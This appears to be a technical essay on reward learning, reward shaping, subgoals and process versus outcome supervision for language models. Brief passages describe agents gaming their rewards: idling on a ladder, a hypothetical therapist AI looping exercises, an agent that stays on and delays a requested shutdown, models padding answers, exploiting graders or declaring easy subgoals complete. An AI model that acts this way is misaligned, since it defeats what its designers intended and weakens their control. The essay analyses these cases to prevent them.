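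Marklund and colleagues point out that the game has both properties. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can reach the goal only once, but it can stand on the ladder for any length of time. A video of the experiment also shows a high learned reward as the agent climbs. This fits their explanation, although one video cannot rule out other errors in the learned reward. In another game, Private Eye, the agent paced back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it jumped and missed. They think this has a separate cause, which is that the learned reward was also high when the agent nearly caught him.

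Their other examples are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A reward learned from professional transcripts would probably be high for the short exercises, because they lead to recovery. But a cured patient stops coming, so the system could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. Another is an agent whose user wants it to shut down. If the learned reward is high for steps towards shutdown, the agent can get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

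### How people's choices mix reward and value

In the therapist example, nobody decided to reward the short exercises as an end. The reward came from data about people's choices. The standard way to learn a reward from such data, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, shows a person two short clips of behaviour and asks which is better. It assumes that the person compares the partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip:

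probability of choosing clip A over clip B = σ(rewards in A − rewards in B)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 1/2 when the two sums are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training then adjusts the reward function to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

This assumption is often implausible. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car hasn't hit anything yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

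Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people instead compare the bootstrapped return, which adds an estimate of what will follow the clip:

bootstrapped return = rewards in the clip + V(last state)

V represents the person's expectations, which may be wrong. A chess player who cares only about winning may still prefer a clip that ends with the capture of a queen. The standard method has no term for expectations, so it can account for this choice only by assigning a reward to the capture.

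Marklund and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that the standard method can learn V* itself, up to a constant, as the reward. The theorem assumes that people choose by bootstrapped return with V = V*, that each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, that the comparisons link all the states, and that there is unlimited data. The reward in the starting state is the same in both clips and cancels, so the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states the agent reaches. The standard method treats that difference as a difference in reward.

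In the three-state example, suppose one clip shows the agent moving from the common state to the intermediate state, and the other shows it staying in the common state. The difference in value is 18.63, so people almost always choose the first clip. The method therefore assigns the intermediate state a reward 18.63 higher than the common state's, when its true reward is 1 lower.

Theorem 3 shows that the best policy under this reward stays in the intermediate state for every ε between 0 and 1, provided M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). When ε = 1/100, M only has to exceed about 1.01, and it must already exceed 1 for the goal to be worth pursuing. Even when ε = 1/2, so that the agent can return to the goal quickly, any M above about 2.33 is enough. Completely conflating the means with the goal therefore does harm in cases where a small bonus would not.

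Real comparisons usually show longer clips, from which Marklund and colleagues expect the standard method to learn a mixture of reward and value. Longer clips should reduce the share of V in this mixture, because V counts only once, at the end of each clip, while the rewards accumulate along the way. But Theorem 1 shows that in some environments even a small share of V is enough to cause misalignment.

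### Judging a clip by its mistakes

In their 2022 paper, Knox and his co-workers propose instead that people compare the regret of each clip, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of optimal. The regret of a single step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the negative of the optimal advantage, and the regret of a clip is the sum over its steps. Only suboptimal actions add to it.

To test this, the researchers taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each step cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, and some squares had a coin worth 1 or a roadblock that cost 1. Participants learned these amounts as dollars and practised driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from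 50 people.

The regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss (lower is better). These losses correspond to assigning probabilities of roughly 57, 54 and 50 per cent to people's actual answers. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is good evidence that people consider what will happen after a clip. But both models leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained, and the participants had learned the true rewards beforehand.

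In a game without chance, a clip's regret equals V*(first state) minus its bootstrapped return. Regret therefore adjusts for where the agent started, which bootstrapped return doesn't. Suppose one clip shows the agent staying in the intermediate state for a step, and another shows it trying to leave the common state and failing. The first clip has the higher bootstrapped return (−1 + 18.63 = 17.63, against 0), so a person who judges by prospects prefers it. The second has the lower regret (0, against 1.19) because trying to leave was the right decision even though it failed, so a person who judges by mistakes prefers that one.

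This difference determines whether the standard method learns to reward idling next to the goal or to penalise it. The delivery experiment doesn't show which kind of judgement people make. It mainly compared regret with partial return, and the correlation combined the van's prospects at the start and end of a clip into a single change.

Experiments on teaching suggest that people judge individual decisions. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Mark Ho and colleagues, which found that people's feedback often indicates how good an action is compared with the best one available, rather than how much immediate reward it brings. An agent that treats this feedback as reward can learn to stay in states that earn nothing. Ho and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of a later paper, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (2019).

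### Why the exact advantage is safe

If people choose by regret but the developer assumes they choose by partial return, the standard method learns an estimate of the optimal advantage A*, which the developer then uses as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this would do no harm if the estimate were exact. Shaping the original reward with V* as the potential gives A*, so using A* as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged.

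They also give a short direct proof. In every state, the best action has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative advantage. An agent rewarded with A* can therefore never collect more than zero in total, and it collects zero only by always taking the best action. The most it can collect later is zero whatever it does now, so the discount factor doesn't change which actions are best.

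The three-state example shows how rewarding A* differs from rewarding V*. If the proxy is V*, the agent receives 18.63 for every step it stays in the intermediate state. If the proxy is A*, it receives −1.19 for each of those steps and 0 for moving on. V* measures how good the agent's current state is, so the reward continues for as long as the agent stays there. A* measures whether the agent's last action was the best one available, so the agent is penalised for staying when it should move on.

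Marklund and Van Roy extend the result to the advantage relative to any fixed policy, even a poor one. Using that advantage as the reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

### When the advantage is only an estimate

In practice, the developer has only an estimate of A*, learned from a limited number of choices. The estimate is especially likely to be off by a constant. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every estimated advantage changes both totals equally and leaves the predicted choice unchanged. Choices between such clips therefore cannot determine the constant, and the highest estimate in each state may not be zero.

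As with any constant bonus in a task with episodes, advantage estimates that are too high encourage the agent to delay finishing, and estimates that are too low encourage it to finish early. A human teacher who says "good" after every correct step gives feedback that is too high, because the advantage of a correct step is zero.

Knox and colleagues used small grid worlds and simulated preferences based on regret to compare agents that maximised the sum of estimated advantages with agents that took the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state. Raising every estimate by the same constant does not affect the second group's choices, because the same action still has the highest estimate.

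In 30 random grid worlds, the agents that maximised the sum did poorly when the clips never continued past the end of an episode. The researchers then let the clips continue, with the agent staying in the final state and receiving zero reward. The change gave the learning method a known zero for comparison, moved the highest estimate in each state closer to zero, and made the two kinds of agent perform similarly.

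The researchers also looked for the cause of the remaining differences. In 1,080 further runs, the two methods performed differently in only 75. They had predicted which method would do better from the loop with the highest total estimate. If that total is positive, an agent that maximises the sum will repeat the loop forever, and if it is negative, the agent will end the episode. The prediction was correct in 73 of the 75 cases, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal.

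Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking the advantage for a reward is "not particularly harmful" once the clips continue past the end of the episode. They also found that agents learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward, as one would expect from a heavily shaped reward. But they warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode often remains. That bias could matter more than the average score for a therapist, or for an agent that someone wants to shut down.

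### Separating the goal from the means

A provider who finds an AI therapist repeating one-minute exercises can reduce the reward for them. Marklund and colleagues object that the system may then find another intermediate step to repeat, which will need its own correction. The designer could instead reward the agent for changes in the learned function, as in potential-based shaping. The gains and losses would then cancel out over any loop, including loops that pass through the goal, so the agent would still need a separate reward for the goal. To set that reward, the designer would have to know which part of the mixture was the true reward.

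Knox and colleagues recommend taking the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state, without adding up the estimates. They argue that developers of chat assistants have been doing something similar unintentionally. In the usual training method, the learned score for a reply affects only that reply, and scores are not summed over the conversation. This is the right way to use the scores if they estimate advantage. Training an assistant to maximise the total score over a conversation would bring the problem back, because an assistant with positive scores would gain by keeping the conversation going.

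This remedy can fail because it relies on people knowing which actions are best. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid and wrongly believes a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right. That person's feedback makes driving into the left wall look like an excellent move, so a robot that follows the estimated advantage will keep driving into the wall. The estimated advantage combines the person's goal, which is right, with their false belief about how to reach it.

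Marklund and Van Roy's own remedy is to use the bootstrapped return to learn the reward and the person's expectations as two separate functions, r and V. A state contributes only its reward in the middle of a clip and only its value at the end, so comparisons that show the same state in both positions can separate the two. They prove that, under their assumptions, the learned r expresses the person's goals even when V is wrong. The method also works if people choose by partial return, because V can then be zero everywhere. If people choose by regret, it works only if their beliefs are correct.

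The experiment used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 by 5 grid, one of whom believed the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons for reasonable accuracy. That is a lot for such a small grid, and the experiment didn't include real people, whose opinions can be inconsistent. Learning also became much slower when the simulated people gave more weight to their expectations, which is when separating those expectations from the reward is most needed.

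A simpler precaution is to choose the clips so that expectations cancel out. If both clips end in the same state, the person's estimate of what follows is the same for both, even if it is wrong. In the grid experiment, choosing clips this way made learning faster, especially when expectations had a large weight. If people judge by regret, the clips also need to start in the same state.

But comparisons of this kind cannot show which of two final states is better, since no pair includes both. The person has to compare complete episodes instead, because these leave no later outcomes to anticipate. Complete episodes of different lengths also help to determine the constant that clips of equal length cannot. A person can reasonably watch two complete games of Montezuma's Revenge, but comparing two complete courses of therapy would mean reading months of transcripts.

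## How should subgoals be chosen and scored?

The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge trapped an agent although nobody had set it as a goal. Designers also set intermediate goals on purpose, because long tasks are hard to learn in one piece. Suppose a robot has to make twelve correct moves in a row, with four choices each time. There are 4¹² (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, and a robot that tries them at random learns nothing until it hits the right one. If it gets a signal after getting the first four moves right, then the next four, then the last four, it has to search only three sets of 4⁴ = 256 sequences, or 768 in total.

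### Options

The standard description of such a division is the options framework, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option is a small policy for part of a task. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, list its three components:

- an initiation set, the states in which the option can start
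- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option is running
- a termination function, which determines when it stops.

A delivery robot could start the option "leave the depot" anywhere inside the depot, drive towards a door, and end the option once it is outside. A higher-level policy chooses between options as it would between single moves, so a trip of forty steps may need only three or four decisions. The robot can also reuse the option for every customer.

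The option's policy still needs a training signal, and the reward for delivery may be too far away to help. The designer therefore gives the option its own score, such as −1 for each step until the robot is outside. Although the designer values leaving the depot only as a means to delivery, the option's policy is trained as if getting outside were the entire goal, because nothing that happens afterwards affects its score.

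### A room with two exits

Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ method, published in 2000, divides a task into a hierarchy of subtasks, each with its own policy and value function. His paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes two kinds of optimality. The overall policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best by that subtask's own score, given the policies of the subtasks below it. It is hierarchically optimal if it has the highest return that the hierarchy allows.

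*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) illustrates the difference with a choice between exits. Suppose the robot's depot has two doors and a loading hatch. Each step carries a penalty of 1, without discounting, and the designer has divided the task into "leave by a door" and "drive to the customer".

| Exit | Steps to the exit | Steps from there to the customer | Total |
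|---|---|---|---|
| West door | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| East door | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Loading hatch | 3 | 2 | 5 |

In the first subtask, the west door scores −2 and the east door scores −4, so a recursively optimal robot leaves by the west door and takes 12 steps. A hierarchically optimal robot leaves by the east door and takes 7 steps. Neither uses the hatch, because the designer's division of the task doesn't include it, so a hierarchically optimal policy can fall short of the best possible policy.

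MAXQ calculates the value of choosing a subtask as the value of the subtask itself plus the value of completing the rest of the task. Here that is −2 − 10 = −12, which is correct. But the correct estimate doesn't help, because the higher level has only one subtask for leaving, and that subtask's policy always picks the west door.

Dietterich chose the weaker standard because it lets the agent solve each subtask without reference to its context. The robot can learn to leave the depot once and use the same policy for every delivery, but some trips will be longer than necessary if the best exit depends on the destination. The designer can reduce this problem by splitting the subtask in two, one for each door, and letting the higher level choose between them. The tutorial also mentions giving the subtask the relevant information about its context, here the customer's address. The robot then has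 more to learn, since it needs a policy for each kind of destination.

MAXQ also allows a pseudo-reward, an extra amount that depends on where a subtask ends. A pseudo-reward of −3 for the west door would lower its score to −5, so the robot would choose the east door, even for customers on the west side. According to *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016), the pseudo-reward affects only the learning of the subtask's own policy and does not count in the subtask's value. MAXQ therefore keeps two estimates, one with the pseudo-reward and one without. The higher level uses the one without, so collecting the pseudo-reward adds nothing to the value of starting a subtask.

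### Rewarding checkpoints

A designer can also keep a single policy and add a reward for each subgoal the agent reaches. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) calculated how much computation this saves. They studied deterministic environments with subgoals that the agent can reach at most once per episode, such as picking up a key that it then keeps.

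Zhai and colleagues measured how much computation learning takes by counting rounds of value iteration. This method starts with a value of zero for every state, then repeatedly recalculates each value from the rewards and values one step ahead. If only the goal has a reward, its influence spreads by one step per round. An agent that starts 8 steps away therefore needs 8 rounds before it can follow rising values to the goal. Rewards at checkpoints spread in the same way, so the agent only needs enough rounds to cover the longest gap between one checkpoint and the next. In their example, two checkpoints reduced the number of rounds from 8 to 3.

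This result applies to the "one-way single-path" setting, in which every route to the goal passes through all the checkpoints in the same order. The agent still finds the shortest path, because no route offers more checkpoints than another. In a small maze of this kind, an agent with checkpoint rewards reached the goal in all 100 trials after 36 training episodes, while an agent rewarded only at the goal reached it in 10 of them.

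In the one-way multi-path setting, different routes pass through different checkpoints. Rewarding checkpoints still saves computation, but as long as the goal's reward is not too large in comparison, the agent heads for the nearest checkpoint, which may not be on the shortest path. Zhai and colleagues tested this in a maze with three routes through locked doors. The agent received a reward of 2 for each key it picked up and each door it opened. With a reward of 10 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, it settled on a 24-step route, although the shortest took 12 steps.

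The shorter route increased the discounted reward for reaching the goal from about 0.9 to 3.1. This gain of 2.2 was too small to make up for collecting fewer bonuses from keys and doors. Before discounting, these bonuses totalled 12 on the longer route and 4 on the shortest. When the experimenters raised the goal reward to 1,000, the gain rose to about 225, more than all the bonuses together. The agent then learned the shorter route, but slowly. After 150 episodes, all 100 trials reached the goal, in an average of 22.5 steps, and after 1,550 episodes the average was still 13.

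### Why paying once is not enough

If an agent can collect a reward only once, it gains nothing by circling back for it, as the cyclist did. Zhai and colleagues give an example with a repeatable reward, in which a state worth 100 is next to a goal worth 10. The agent can stay in that state by driving into a wall, and it collects another 100 each time. At a discount factor of 0.9, collecting a reward at every step forever is worth ten times the reward itself, so even a repeatable bonus slightly above 1 would keep the agent from a goal worth 10 that is one step away.

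They found a milder version of this problem in Pacman, where the agent has to eat all the food before a ghost catches it. The agent received a reward of 10 for winning and -10 for losing.

| Additional reward | Wins after 1,000 episodes | Wins after 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 per piece of food | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 per piece of food | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 per piece of food and 1 per step survived | 2.5% | 12.9% |

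The agent can eat each piece of food only once and has to eat all of it to win, so even a large reward for eating did little harm. Survival is also necessary for winning, but the agent could collect the reward for surviving at every step. It learned to dodge the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost eventually caught it. Zhai and colleagues recommend keeping repeatable rewards small compared with the reward for the goal. They cite OpenAI's agents for the strategy game Dota 2, which received 5 for winning, 2.25 to 4.5 for destroying a tower, and 0.006 for gaining gold.

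Even a subgoal that is necessary and rewarded only once can change the best policy if the task includes penalties. When the parcel robot was penalised 2 for entering the flower bed, the path returned 7.29 and the bed 7, so the path was better. Suppose the designer adds a single bonus of 2 for passing the customer's gate, which the robot reaches on the last step of either route. The bed now returns −2 + 0.9 × 12 = 8.8 and the path 0.729 × 12 = 8.75, so the robot should drive through the flowers. Both routes earn the same bonus, but discounting makes it worth more on the shorter route. Zhai and colleagues' guarantee of the shortest path does not cover this case, because they assume that no reward is negative, and the owner does not want the shortest path here anyway.

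### Connecting a subgoal to the main reward

In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Sutton and his co-workers propose avoiding such conflicts by keeping the original reward inside the subtask. Suppose the quickest way to the depot's east door crosses a freshly painted floor, and the main reward includes a penalty for driving over wet paint. A subtask scored only by the number of steps would teach the robot to cross the paint. If the subtask keeps the main reward, the robot receives the same penalty for crossing the paint as it would in the undivided task.

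But the robot can't tell which door to use from the penalties along the way alone. The subtask's score must also include an estimate of the value of the place where it ends. If the designer adds −10 for the west door and −3 for the east door, the scores become −12 and −7, which are the returns for the whole trip. If the estimates are right, the best door for the subtask is then also the best for the main task. But the estimates have to change with the customer's address, so the subtask loses the independence from context that Dietterich wanted to keep.

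Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, use subgoals to guide learning without making the agent go through them. Their agent has estimates of the reward it will collect on the way from one subgoal to another and of its chance of getting there, with an allowance for discounting. It uses these to calculate a value for each subgoal:

value of g = max over next subgoals g′ of [ reward on the way to g′ + discounted chance of reaching g′ × value of g′ ]

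It calculates a value for any ordinary state from nearby subgoals in the same way. It then uses these values as the potential function in potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

In the depot, with the doors and the customer as subgoals, the west door has a value of −10, the east door −3 and the robot's starting point −7. Shaping adds 7 to the return of every complete trip, so a trip now returns −5 by the west door, 0 by the east door and 2 by the hatch. The shaping guides the robot to the east door, but if the robot finds the hatch while exploring, it can learn that the hatch is better. By contrast, Lo and colleagues describe a planning method from 2015 that restricts the agent to moving between landmarks, so the agent could use the hatch only if someone made the hatch a landmark.

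They tested the method in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with a reward only at the goal. After one episode of random movement, a simple learning algorithm had updated its estimate for just one action, the last before the goal. With values from the subgoals, it had received useful feedback on every action it had tried, and it learned much faster over the following episodes. But the gain depended on the choice of subgoals, and very poorly chosen ones made learning worse. The researchers also supplied the subgoals and trained the estimates beforehand, so the experiment leaves out much of the work a designer would face in a new environment.

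### Asking people for subgoals

Okudo and Yamada got their subgoals from people. Naming a few places on a good route is easier than demonstrating the whole route, especially if the demonstration requires skill in controlling a robot arm. They recruited ten people aged 23 to 60, half of them computer science students, for two navigation tasks. Each person used a web page to choose an ordered series of subgoals. A third task was to pick up an object and place it somewhere else.

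An obvious way to use these subgoals would be to give each one a high potential and everything else zero. The agent would then receive a reward for arriving at a subgoal and a penalty for leaving it on the very next step. Okudo and Yamada instead use the potential

Φ = η × (number of subgoals reached so far)

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. The potential stays high after the agent moves on. If η = 1 and the discount is 0.99, reaching the second subgoal earns 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98, and each step after that costs 0.02 until the agent reaches the third. These small charges gradually take back the bonuses, as the shaping theorem requires. Because the potential depends on past events, Okudo and Yamada had to extend the theorem to potentials that depend on the history of states. Their proof assumes an endless episode, so a task that ends still needs Grześ's correction for the last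 step.

The agent learned faster with these subgoals than with randomly chosen subgoals or without shaping. People can also be wrong about how to reach a goal, like the person who thought a robot could drive through walls. With this kind of shaping, a mistaken subgoal can delay learning but doesn't change the best policy.

### Agents that use language

Recent language-model agents often have to complete twenty or more steps before they receive a reward for success. *ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small vision-language model to do simulated household tasks, such as washing an apple and putting it in the refrigerator. The model received a reward of 4 for completing the task, 1 the first time it met each of the task's conditions, and −0.5 for an action that the simulator could not carry out. Washing the apple met one of the conditions, so it earned 1 the first time and nothing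 if repeated.

These subgoals come from the formal definition of the task, so any successful agent has to complete most of them. The bonuses still differ from potential-based shaping, because an agent that washes the apple but never gets it to the refrigerator keeps its reward of 1. Shaping with the correction for the last step would cancel that reward.

The model succeeded on 60 per cent of household tasks of types not seen in training with all the rewards, and on 46 per cent with the reward for success alone. In shorter tasks with a simulated robot arm, the additional rewards raised success by only 2.1 percentage points. This fits the expectation that subgoals help most when the goal is far away. But rewarding only the subgoals, or only penalising bad actions, produced limited gains, so the subgoal rewards alone do not explain the 14-point improvement on household tasks.

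Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, let a language model write its own subgoals and decide when it has reached them. It then replaces the detailed record of each completed subgoal with a short summary, so that it has less text to read at later steps. A positive reward for each subgoal would be risky in this design, because the model could set itself easy subgoals or declare them complete. Diao and colleagues therefore pay 10 for completing the task and nothing for reaching a subgoal. They subtract 0.1 when the output has the wrong format, and for three kinds of mistake that a program can detect by comparing the model's output with the environment:

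- The subgoal doesn't name any object or place that is present.
- The subgoal ends with a message such as "Nothing happens", in an attempt that later succeeds.
- The same action produces the same observation for the third time under one subgoal.

The penalties are small beside the reward of 10, and they have little influence while the model often fails but a large one once success is routine. This is because of how the training method compares attempts. Each step receives the final reward minus any penalties of its own. The method then subtracts the average for all attempts at the same task and divides by the standard deviation. If half the steps belong to successful attempts, a correct step in a successful attempt scores about 1.00 and a penalised one 0.98. If every attempt succeeds and one step in ten has a penalty, the correct steps score 0.33 and the penalised ones −3. In Diao and colleagues'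 tests, doubling the penalty to 0.2 helped early in training but made the later results unstable.

On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a model with 3 billion parameters succeeded in 96.1 per cent of tasks with the full method and 90.3 per cent without the penalties for mistakes. With the penalties, it also did 5.4 and 7.8 percentage points better on two other benchmarks. This is reasonable evidence that penalising detectable mistakes helps, at least in environments that report failed actions as clearly as these do.

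The evidence for the subgoals themselves is harder to interpret. Diao and colleagues report a success rate of 73.9 per cent on ALFWorld without subgoals, but that version also lost the summaries, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of subgoals from that of having less text to read. Its results are also identical, in all six types of task, to those reported for two other training methods, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The basic method on which HIPIF builds scored 73.4 per cent, so the overall gap is plausible even if the table contains an error.

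### A checklist for designers

- Can the agent collect the reward for the subgoal more than once? If so, compare what it would get from collecting the reward indefinitely with what it would get from finishing the task. It is safer to record which subgoals the agent has reached and pay for each only once, or to use potential-based shaping.
- Does every acceptable route pass through the subgoal? If not, add up the discounted bonuses on each route and check that they don't make a worse route more attractive. If every route does pass through it, check whether the bonus makes speed worth more than a cost the agent is supposed to avoid.
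- Does the score for the subgoal include the main reward? It should include the costs on the way and an estimate of what follows. If it leaves out either, test the agent where the easiest way to reach the subgoal causes damage or makes the next part of the task harder.

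## Should a language model be trained on its steps or only on its final answers?

A program can check whether a robot has washed an apple. Reasoning is harder to grade because a process reward can measure either a step's soundness or its progress, which is how much the step changes the chance of a right answer.

Suppose a language model is solving a puzzle whose answer is 12 and starts with an even chance of getting it right. After each step, a researcher has the model finish the solution many times and counts how often it arrives at 12.

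| Step | Sound? | Chance of a right answer afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the puzzle correctly | Yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sets up the right equation | Yes | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Remarks that puzzles of this type usually come out at 12 | No | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| Gives 12 as the answer | No, it rests on the guess | 1 | +0.10 |

The guess gets the same progress grade as the equation, although it proves nothing. Conversely, a valid piece of algebra can get a good soundness grade but a bad progress grade if it makes the problem messier and lowers the model's chance of reaching the right answer. Progress grades always add up to the final result minus the chance of success at the start, or 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 in this example. They spread an outcome reward over the steps, whereas soundness grades can be bad even when the final answer is right.

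The shared name "process reward" can obscure this difference. *AutoPSV* (2024), for example, describes training a model to estimate the chance of a right answer from the steps so far. The method then labels steps by how much that estimate changes, and uses a threshold to locate the first error. The paper calls this process supervision, but the labels come entirely from final answers. Such a grader needs problems with known answers. Without them, as *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) points out, a supervisor can judge the reasoning only by whether it is logical and consistent.

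### The early case for grading steps

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first large comparison of the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained language models on grade-school mathematics problems and measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a right answer contained faulty reasoning. Training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as training on steps, and needed less human labelling. But correct reasoning required either feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated that feedback. Compared with the previous best results, their best system reduced wrong answers from 16.8 to 12.7 per cent, and faulty reasoning behind right answers from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent.

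This was a weak case for grading steps if an evaluator cares only about answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, made a stronger one using harder problems from the MATH dataset. People marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The researchers used the resulting 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to train a process reward model, and they trained a second reward model only on whether final answers were right.

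To compare the reward models, the researchers had a language model write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Each reward model then picked the solution it scored highest. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2 per cent of problems, and the outcome reward model did so for 72.4 per cent. The most common answer was right for 69.6 per cent. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the advantage of process supervision at about 8 per cent, because 78.2 is about 8 per cent higher than 72.4.

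OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) stresses that having people grade the steps for soundness worked better "even when judged by outcomes", since the researchers scored the results by final answers. It also gives a reason unrelated to accuracy, that rewarding steps trains a model to reason in ways people endorse. OpenAI called this a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better.

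The experiment is limited evidence for training a language model on its steps, because it used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A reward model that chooses well may still provide a poor training signal, because a model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward models' training sets also differed in size and in how the researchers had chosen the solutions. Lightman and colleagues ran smaller experiments with matched data, and step grading still did better.

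### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose training relied mainly on outcomes. An early version, R1-Zero, received rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answers in the required format, but not for the quality of the reasoning. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, published the same week, also did without process reward models, as did many later reasoning models.

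DeepSeek's researchers had tried a process reward model and gave three reasons for abandoning it.

- In general reasoning, it is hard to say what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and people cannot label on the scale required.
- The model in training learns to exploit a learned grader. Retraining the grader takes more computing power and complicates the whole procedure.

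They still thought such models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs, so the two results are compatible.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages. For the final R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The reward slightly lowered accuracy, but the researchers kept it because people preferred the result. In this small case, a developer rewarded a quality of the reasoning for the reader's sake rather than to improve the answers.

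### Progress as an advantage

Progress grading avoids some of DeepSeek's difficulties because it needs no human judgement of correctness. Amrith Setlur and colleagues developed the idea in *Rewarding Progress* (2024), defining a step's progress as the chance of reaching a right answer after the step minus the chance before it. In a text, where each step leads to exactly one new state, this difference is the step's advantage in the reinforcement learning sense.

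Setlur and colleagues measure this advantage using a separate model, the prover, which finishes the solutions. Every step would have a progress of zero if the prover were so strong that it reached 12 from any point in the puzzle, or so weak that it never did. The model in training is also a poor choice, because ordinary outcome training already uses that model's own advantage. The best prover succeeds from good positions but not from bad ones, and it may be weaker than the model it helps to train.

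On mathematics problems, adding progress grades to the outcome reward during training raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent compared with outcome rewards alone, and the model needed only a fifth to a sixth as many examples to learn as much. For an evaluator who wants right answers, this is better evidence than the experiment with MATH, because here the grades were used to train the model that wrote the solutions.

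Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, confirm that the exact advantage is a safe reward. They also examine the common alternative of rewarding each step with the chance of success instead of the change in that chance. A model trained this way would earn 0.9 for every sentence that left its chance of success at 0.9, so it could earn more by padding its answer. This is the same mistake as rewarding an agent for waiting next to the goal. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which the policy that maximizes this reward falls short of the largest possible return by at least a third.

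Neither version helps an evaluator who objects to the guess in the puzzle. If the guess also helps the prover, a better estimate of progress will only reward the guess more reliably.

### Is it harder to learn from outcomes?

Jia and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, a model doesn't need far more examples to learn from final outcomes than from grades for every step, even though the step grades contain more information. They consider learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes, each labelled only with its total reward. Their method fits a reward function whose values for the individual steps add up to the recorded totals, then uses those values as if someone had graded each step.

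Fitting a reward function to totals can give accurate estimates for parts of a route, even though an overestimate for one step can cancel an underestimate for another. Suppose many of a robot's delivery routes pass through the same crossroads. What happens after the crossroads doesn't depend on how the robot got there, so the records combine many beginnings with many endings. An error in one beginning can't cancel the error in every ending, so a reward function that fits all the totals must be nearly right about both parts.

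Their Theorem 1 limits the error in the estimated return of a new policy. Up to a constant, and with high probability, the error is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of episodes, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the permitted probability of failure. C measures coverage, which is how much more often the new policy takes any particular action in a particular state than the policy that produced the records.

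To see why coverage matters, suppose a robot passes twenty forks in the road, and the branches rejoin after each one. The old policy chooses at random and the new one always goes left. At each fork, the new policy goes left twice as often as the old one, so C = 2. The theorem depends only on this comparison at each fork. Earlier analyses of learning from totals compared whole routes instead, and the new policy takes the route with twenty left turns 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often as the old one.

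The result is less useful for language models. If the state is everything written so far, different beginnings never lead to the same state, so the twenty forks never rejoin and C is also about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that write one token at a time. Their claim that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision still holds, up to powers of H, but in the worst case both need an enormous number of examples. The theorem also covers only recorded data, and Jia and colleagues leave learning from new attempts to future work.

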